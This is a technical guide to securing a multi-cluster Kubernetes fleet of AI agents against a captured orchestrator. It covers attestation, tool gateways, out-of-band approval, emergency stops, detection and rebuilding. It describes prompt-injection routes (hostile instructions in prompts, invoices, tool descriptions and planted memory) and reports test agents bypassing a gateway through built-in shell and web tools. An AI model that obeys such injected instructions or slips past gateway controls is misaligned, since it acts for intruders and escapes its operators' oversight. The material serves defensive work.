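Edgeless Systems' *Confidential Kubernetes Security Analysis* points out that a compromised control plane can still reach all data on nodes with encrypted memory, because the kubelet on each node carries out its commands. The protected environment therefore has to reject some of those commands. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, gives each pod its own protected virtual machine. Red Hat says that cluster administrators then keep control of the cluster but can't read the data or secrets inside these machines.

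Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) describe a second option in *C8s*, which protects whole nodes. A program on each node runs only images from a signed list, whatever the control plane requests. Their company, Confidential.ai, developed the system for hosted services such as EKS, where the customer can't verify the control plane and has to treat it as untrusted.

### What a captured control plane can still do

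The attestation service's checks on the operating system and the image don't cover a system prompt, model address or approval list that the control plane supplies separately. An intruder could put hostile instructions in the invoice checker's prompt, and the attestation service would still give it the payment key because the program itself is approved. The organisation can close this gap by building the settings into the image or having the attestation service deliver them. Red Hat (2026) notes that Trustee, the attestation service of Confidential Containers, can release configuration as well as keys.

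The second gap is federation, because an attacker who controls the control plane can get a token signed for the invoice checker's account and exchange it for the agent's cloud role without touching the protected virtual machine. To prevent this, the role has to stop accepting cluster tokens, and the agent has to get its cloud credentials through attestation instead.

If the example organisation closes both gaps for every agent, capturing the hub has these consequences:

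| What the intruder can do | Ordinary fleet | With attestation for all secrets, settings and cloud access |
|---|---|---|
| Read agents' secrets | 1,800 | 0 |
| Use agents' cloud roles | 90 | 0 |
| Rewrite an agent that keeps its credentials | 900 | 0 |
| Stop or starve agents | 900 | 900 |
| Put another program in an agent's place | 900, with the agents' credentials | 900, without them |

As in the fourth row, Asad and colleagues say that a hostile control plane can refuse to start programs, shut down their virtual machines or cut their network connections. A replacement program is also a risk. A fake invoice checker couldn't release payments, but it would still receive invoices from any system that sends them to the usual address without asking for proof of identity.

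Attestation doesn't improve an agent's judgement. An approved agent can still follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. A repair agent that queries a compromised API server for the cluster's state may receive false information and act on it with valid credentials.

### Costs and use in 2026

Confidential computing needs processors that support it and, if the organisation runs models on its own GPUs, NVIDIA's H100 or later. Asad and colleagues say that giving each pod its own protected machine means adapting every program, so they also offer protection for whole nodes. The organisation must still partly trust the cloud provider. Researchers showed with the BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.Fail attacks that someone with physical access to a running machine can defeat current designs.

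Daily upkeep may be the larger burden. Each update to the protected software can change the digests or signatures that the attestation service has to accept. Agents that restart on the new version before anyone approves it can't get their keys. An intruder can also start an old version with a known flaw and receive its secrets if nobody has withdrawn its approval.

The attestation service is also a new trust root. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* says the service should run in a trusted environment. In the example fleet, this requirement rules out any cluster the hub can change, because an intruder on the hub could otherwise approve their own software. A single service for all six clusters would hold 1,800 secrets, so each cell should have its own.

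*Cloud engineering teams must protect AI agent data in use* (Anthony, 2026) reports that cloud engineers at Mastercard use confidential computing as their agents move into production on Kubernetes. The article is based on an interview at an industry conference in November and includes no measurements or number of agents. In June, Red Hat described confidential containers for its own Kubernetes product on customers' physical machines, and in July the cloud provider kvant was building on the same open-source project. These accounts come from companies that sell or run the technology, and none reports an attack by an intruder who controlled the orchestrator.

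## Stopping, checking and rebuilding a fleet without trusting the orchestrator

Confidential computing hides an agent's keys from a compromised cluster, but keeping the keys out of the cluster is simpler. An agent gateway, such as Archestra in Ramhit's design, can hold the tool credentials and handle every tool call. If it runs outside the clusters, on machines that the hub can't change, it can still refuse an agent's calls after an intruder has taken over the orchestrator.

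### What the gateway checks

Suppose the invoice checker wants to pay a supplier. Its request to the gateway might amount to this:

```yaml
agent:      aws-cluster-1/finance/invoice-checker
on_behalf:  none
tool:       release_payment
arguments:  {invoice: 20418, supplier: S-471, amount: 8200, currency: EUR}
```

The gateway then works through these steps:

1. It verifies the agent's identity token, including which cluster issued it. If the agent is acting for a person, it verifies that person's token too.
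2. It checks that this agent may use `release_payment`.
3. It checks the arguments. The supplier might have to be on an approved list, for example, and the amount below a limit.
4. If the payment needs approval, the gateway holds the call until a person approves it.
5. It adds the payment credential, makes the call, records it and returns the result without the credential.

A list of permitted tools can't replace step 3. As Podala Narasimha points out, the harm often comes from the arguments, since an agent uses the same tool to scale a program to three copies or to zero. The gateway also has to look up what the arguments refer to. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) argues that a security boundary must examine the operation that would run and the resource it would affect. If invoice 20418 belongs to another supplier, the payment should fail, though each argument looks valid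 by itself.

The accounting system usually can't make these checks. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), systems behind a tool server can identify only the server, not the agent that made the request.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested how much a gateway on a separate machine helps. Without the gateway, 15 language models refused between 38% and 100% of eight attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. None of the attacks succeeded when the gateway was in place. In a separate set of banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The work is a single-author preprint, and the same collection of incidents inspired both the gateway's design and the eight attacks, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems.

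Agents can also bypass a gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools of two agent programs switched on, the models used them and never called the gateway. An organisation therefore has to disable such tools, and the systems behind the gateway should refuse connections from anywhere else.

### The gateway as a new point of concentration

*AI Identity* (2026) describes privilege concentration, in which an intruder who compromises one tool server gets the permissions of every tool behind it. A gateway concentrates privilege on a larger scale. In the example fleet, each agent has two secrets, a model key and a tool login. If the gateway holds them all, an intruder who reads every Kubernetes Secret in a member cluster no longer gets that cluster's 300 agent secrets, but one who takes over the gateway gets all 1,800.

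An intruder in the cluster can still request tokens in the name of the cluster's 150 agents. Until somebody tells the gateway to stop trusting that cluster, it will accept those tokens, and the intruder can do whatever the rules allow the agents to do.

In 2026, attackers repeatedly targeted LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to language models and tools. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw that let someone without a login read, and perhaps change, the gateway's database, which could give access to the credentials the gateway manages. The US government added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May.

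A second exploited flaw followed within a month, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers could combine it with a flaw in another component to run commands on the gateway without logging in, though nobody had confirmed such an attack.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's release system published a malicious version of the gateway. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) explains that the malware searched the gateway's database for stored model-provider keys. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials.

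A gateway can also be a single point of failure in the ordinary sense. LiteLLM (2026) describes outages in April that began when the gateway's database briefly stopped responding. The gateway froze, typically for 30 to 120 seconds, and failed its health checks. Kubernetes' self-repair then killed it, turning a short database problem into a full gateway outage.

### One gateway or several

The table assumes that 150 of the 900 agents can move money, the rest only read and report, and both kinds are spread evenly over the six clusters.

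| Arrangement | Agents whose keys one captured gateway exposes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One gateway for everything | 900 | One outage stops every tool call |
| One per cluster | 150 | Every gateway holds some payment keys |
| One per risk class | 150 that move money, or 750 that don't | Each gateway has to trust all six clusters |
| One per risk class in each cluster | 25 that move money, or 125 that don't | Twelve gateways to maintain |

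A reasonable compromise is one gateway per cluster for ordinary tools, plus a single payments gateway that has much stricter rules and is the only one able to move money. That makes seven gateways in total.

Smaller gateways may also expose agents to fewer malicious tools. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways on 524 tasks. Some showed the agent every tool at the start, while others made it search for the tools it needed. With GPT-5.4, the stronger of the two models tested, both designs completed ordinary tasks about equally well. But indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often with the search design, and almost all of that difference came from malicious tools, probably because an agent can't follow an instruction in a tool description it never reads. If one gateway lists every tool for all 900 agents, a single malicious description can influence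 all of them.

The gateway can limit this risk by keeping a digest of each approved description. Podala Narasimha suggests that the gateway suspend any tool server whose descriptions change.

Separate gateways don't help if they all install the same malicious release. On 21 October, LiteLLM's `latest` and `main-stable` image tags pointed to a malicious version from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). All seven gateways could have installed it then if they followed either tag. The organisation should pin the image by digest and update one gateway at a time.

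The gateways can share rules without sharing credentials. One team writes the policy, signs it and publishes it. Each gateway downloads it with its own read-only login and checks the signature with a public key, which an attacker can't use to sign a fake policy. Each gateway keeps its tool credentials in its own store. Podala Narasimha recommends one policy repository for all clouds, with small additions for differences between them, such as the model's address.

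Whoever controls the signing key could still loosen the rules everywhere, so each gateway also needs local rules that the shared policy can't override. If S is the shared policy and L the local rules, the gateway allows a call c only if

S(c) ∧ L(c),

that is, only if both permit it. An intruder with the signing key could then block all 900 agents, but could not authorise a payment that the local rules forbid.

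### Approval outside the agent's environment

An intruder with the right permissions can edit the approval list in the kagent example. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement. The system borrows Kubernetes's idea of desired state to control which company documents and data an agent receives and what it may do with them, but it is not a version of Kubernetes.

Its first rule limits an agent's authority to part of its user's. If P(u) is the set of operations that user u may perform and P(a) the set for the user's agent, the system requires

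P(a) ⊂ P(u), with P(a) ≠ P(u),

so there is always something the user may do that the agent may not. The system rejects an agent that breaks this rule when somebody registers it. An agent may perform some of its operations freely and others only after the user confirms them in the agent's own interface. The most serious, such as signing a contract, need approval through a channel outside the agent's environment. The agent must be unable to read or write to that channel, and the user must prove their identity there separately, for example with a code on a phone.

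Mouzouni checked the published designs of Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, AWS Bedrock and Google Vertex AI against these three conditions and found that none met all three. Copilot Studio, for instance, can send approval requests by email, but the answer returns to the agent's workflow as data that later steps can read.

The evaluation of Context Kubernetes used a prototype and invented data about a ten-person consulting firm. In eight tests of the approval channel, the prototype rejected every wrong, reused or expired code. In another experiment it blocked all five attacks, while ordinary role-based permissions blocked four and missed an agent emailing confidential prices. The prototype stopped that email only because every email needed strong approval, so a user who approves emails without reading them would still let the prices out.

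The results on disclosure are weaker. The claim of zero unauthorised deliveries is based on seven test cases. Across 200 queries, the full system had 307 leaks, compared with 375 with no controls and none with a simple filter on who may read each document. Mouzouni attributes the full system's leaks to deliberate sharing between departments, which gives agents more complete answers. On this evidence, an organisation that mainly fears disclosure should start with the simple filter.

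The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the service that enforces permissions. If that service ran in one of the example's clusters, an intruder on the hub could disable it. The payment system should therefore check approvals itself. The approver's phone could sign a digest of the tool and its exact arguments, with an expiry time, and the payment system could refuse any payment without a matching signature. An intruder who controls all six clusters could then request payments but not approve them.

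### Why scaling to zero is not an emergency stop

An operator can stop a fleet by telling Kubernetes to run zero copies of every agent. This works for a misbehaving agent in a healthy cluster, but an intruder with administrator rights can set the number back or start the same program under another name. An intruder who controls the control plane machines can also make the API server report that no agents are running when some are. Shutting down every pod does not revoke credentials that the intruder has already copied.

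Podala Narasimha's seven-layer framework includes a rehearsed "kill switch" that revokes the agent's identity and cloud access, scales the agent to zero, isolates it with a network policy and ends its gateway sessions. He argues that revoking the identity is enough even if the pod keeps running. A compromised control plane can undo the scaling and the network policy, but it cannot undo the changes made in the cloud and at the gateway.

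### A stop that works from outside

The people who carry out the stop need logins that don't depend on the hub, the clusters or anything either of them can change. These logins should only be able to start prepared scripts that revoke access, so that someone who stole one could stop 900 agents but not take control of them.

Suppose an intruder has captured one of the AWS clusters, with its 150 agents. The stop proceeds in this order:

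1. Withdraw the clouds' trust in the cluster's tokens. A cloud administrator removes the cluster's issuer wherever a cloud accepts it, including any Google or Azure roles that trust this AWS cluster. The administrator also removes the permissions of the nodes' own cloud roles, which don't depend on cluster tokens. If the intruder may have reached the hub, its cloud credentials have to go first, because they might allow the intruder to restore the trust.
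2. Revoke tool and model keys. The gateway stops accepting tokens from this cluster and ends its agents' sessions. The team revokes any key that an agent held directly with the provider that issued it, since deleting the Kubernetes Secret leaves copies working. This step follows the first because an intruder with a working cloud role might be able to fetch the replacement keys from the cloud's secret store.
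3. Cut the network routes. The team does this in the cloud's own network settings, because NetworkPolicy objects are under the intruder's control, and leaves one route open for investigators.
4. Deal with the pods. Investigators copy the disks, and the memory if they can. The team then shuts down the machines through the cloud and sets the machine group's size to zero so that the cloud doesn't start replacements.

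Some credentials outlive each step:

| After step | What can still work | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cloud trust withdrawn | Cloud sessions that began earlier; cluster tokens at the gateway; stored keys | Expiry for the sessions; step 2 for the rest |
| 2. Keys revoked | Connections that a tool opened earlier and doesn't recheck; keys that nobody listed | Step 3, if the connection runs from the cluster; finding and revoking the forgotten keys |
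| 3. Network cut | Cloud sessions and forgotten keys that the intruder uses from elsewhere | Expiry or revocation |
| 4. Machines shut down | A copied signing key, wherever a service still trusts it | Replacing trust in that key everywhere |

Cached cloud sessions delay the effect, as they do in a control plane outage. On AWS, an administrator can remove this delay for a role by refusing all of its sessions issued before a chosen time.

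The order of the steps matters most when one person has to do everything. A larger team should work on all of them at once. If agents are sending money out, it may be better to cut the network first. The team should expect unfinished work, such as a payment that left the bank but was never entered in the accounting system, and compare the bank's records with the accounting system's before any agent restarts.

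Each key in the stop list needs a test after the revocation step to confirm that it no longer works, because one can be missed. On 27 May, somebody put a configuration file containing the master key to one of LiteLLM's internal systems in a public repository. According to The Vanguard USA, the team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October to gain owner access to the project's code.

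### Detecting a captured orchestrator

Each API server should send its audit log, as events happen, to a separate cloud account where cluster and hub administrators can add records but not change or remove them. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that in the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the release, which made the investigation harder.

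A hash chain makes changes to old records visible. Each record n gets a digest

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ),

where H is the function that calculates the digest. Someone who alters an old record also has to recalculate every later digest. Kodathala points out that an intruder with full control of the log database can do this, so the latest digest has to be copied regularly to another system.

The captured API server can also stop reporting. Each cluster should therefore record a harmless test event every minute, and the log account should raise an alarm if these events stop arriving. Cloud and gateway logs provide a further check because the cluster doesn't write them. For example, gateway calls from an agent that isn't running according to the cluster indicate a problem.

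Elastic (2026), which sells security software, matched the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to its detection rules. The rules cover signals such as requests for service account tokens, accounts checking their own permissions, reads of many Secrets in quick succession and new pods with full access to their node. Elastic also demonstrated its AI-based analysis on a replay with mock data, but this doesn't show how well the rules would pick out an intruder among the normal activity of hundreds of agents.

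Changes to roles, bindings and admission rules are easier to judge. In a fleet that uses GitOps, nearly all of them should match an approved change in the repository, so software can check for a match and report any changes without one. It should read the repository directly, not through the hub.

If no administrator login is supposed to work in more than one cluster, a credential that appears in several is another strong sign of theft. The search has to compare token issuers or certificate fingerprints, because account names repeat across clusters. This alarm would have been hard to use at Hugging Face, where the broker's shared identity normally appeared in several clusters. Dividing the credentials therefore also makes theft easier to notice.

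These alerts have to wake somebody, and the alert at Hugging Face didn't. The logs also need to be protected as secrets. LiteLLM found in March that one of its logging features could record whole request headers, including API keys, so a central log account could hold copies of the keys that the gateway was supposed to protect.

### Rebuilding from sources that the intruder could not change

The captured cluster's records are a poor basis for a new cluster because a backup of etcd may contain the intruder's role bindings, webhooks and altered agents. Intruders also leave programs outside Kubernetes. The malware in two LiteLLM releases in March tried to start privileged pods on every node and could install a backdoor in the node's operating system, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Rebuilding on new machines from reviewed configuration files is safer than cleaning up the old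 cluster.

A valid signature doesn't prove that an image is clean. LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious October version after the attacker redirected the build to a false repository, `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`. Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records named the false repository, so checking the source as well as the signature could have caught the malicious image. The project has since stopped signing with a stored key and now ties each signature to the build that produced it. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an intruder who controls the build may still get a valid signature.

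The team also has to decide which old versions it can trust. In LiteLLM's case, the malicious release appeared on 21 October, but the attacker had access from 10 October and the key had been public since 27 May. A copy from 15 October would predate the malware, but the attacker already had access by then. The safe cutoff is the earliest time an intruder could have got in, here 27 May, 147 days before the release, unless an investigation can rule out an intrusion in the earlier period.

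The order of the rebuild depends on what each part is used to authenticate. If the team restarts agents while the clouds still accept the old signing key, an intruder with a copy of that key can take over the agents' new roles.

1. Give the people doing the work clean computers and new logins.
2. Replace the administrator credentials of the cloud accounts, or start with new accounts.
3. Replace the credentials of the Git organisation, the build system and the registry, and the keys that sign images and configuration. Then rebuild the images.
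4. Create a new hub and new clusters, with new certificate authorities and token-signing keys.
5. Tell the clouds and gateways to trust the new clusters, and issue new tool and model keys.
6. Restart the agents, beginning with those that can only read.

The services should log every attempt to use an old credential, because each one comes from either a part of the system that somebody forgot or an intruder trying to return.

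Before step 6, the team has to check what each agent knows and what it may do. Software can compare prompts, model addresses, tool lists, approval lists and skills with the last trusted release. Tool descriptions are harder to check if an outside company runs the tool server, so the gateway's stored digests help here.

An agent's memory has no approved version to compare with, because the agent writes it as it works. An intruder could have planted a note that a certain supplier needs no checks, and the rebuilt invoice checker would read it. Podala Narasimha recommends recording the source of each memory entry and using a store that can return to an earlier point in time. The team can then restore memory to the safe date, though the agents will lose what they learned after it. It should first copy the current memory as evidence, since kagent's default settings allow deletion after 15 days.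 Saved copies of suspended agents can contain the same planted text and should not be restored.

### Acceptance tests

Each test needs a control. For example, before testing that a cluster administrator's credential fails in other clusters, the tester has to confirm that it works in its own, because an expired credential would also pass the test. The tests use harmless agents and accounts created for the purpose. The time limits are examples, and each organisation should set its own.

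| Test | Pass condition | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Treat one cluster's administrator credential as stolen, and try to alter test agents in all 75 namespaces of the other five clusters | No agent in another cluster changes | Any test agent changes, or the tester finds a login that can write to the hub or another cluster |
| Treat the hub as captured, and publish an agent without the payment approval rule | All six members reject it | One member starts the agent, or the hub can remove the rule |
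| Run the emergency stop without using Kubernetes | Within 15 minutes, no test agent can reach its model, tools or cloud, and copied sessions fail | Any call succeeds after 15 minutes, or someone needs the API server to finish |
| Treat one gateway as captured, and try its credentials elsewhere | They work only for the tools that this gateway serves | A key opens a tool behind another gateway |
| Call a payment tool directly from an agent's pod | The tool refuses the connection | The call succeeds without a gateway record |
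| Use cluster administrator rights to request a payment without approval, then reuse a real approval with a different amount | The payment system refuses both | Either payment goes through |
| Replace a test cluster's signing key, then present a token signed with the old one | Every cloud role, gateway and secret store refuses it | Any service accepts it |
| Switch off a cluster's audit log and create a new administrator | A person responds within ten minutes, and earlier records remain | Nobody responds, or the tester can delete records |
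| Plant a marked sentence in a test agent's prompt, memory and tool description | The recovery check finds all three before the agent restarts | The restarted agent can repeat the sentence |
| Rebuild one cluster in an empty cloud account | The agents work within the agreed time, with approved settings and new keys | Someone has to copy a file or password from the old cluster |

People who didn't build the system should run the tests, since its designers tend to try the routes they already know about. When a test fails, the team should trace the cause as it would for a real intrusion, remove the credential or accepted instruction that made the change possible, and run the test again. The team should also repeat the first test after adding any operator, deployment tool or connection between clusters, because any of these can open a route that didn't exist at the last drill.
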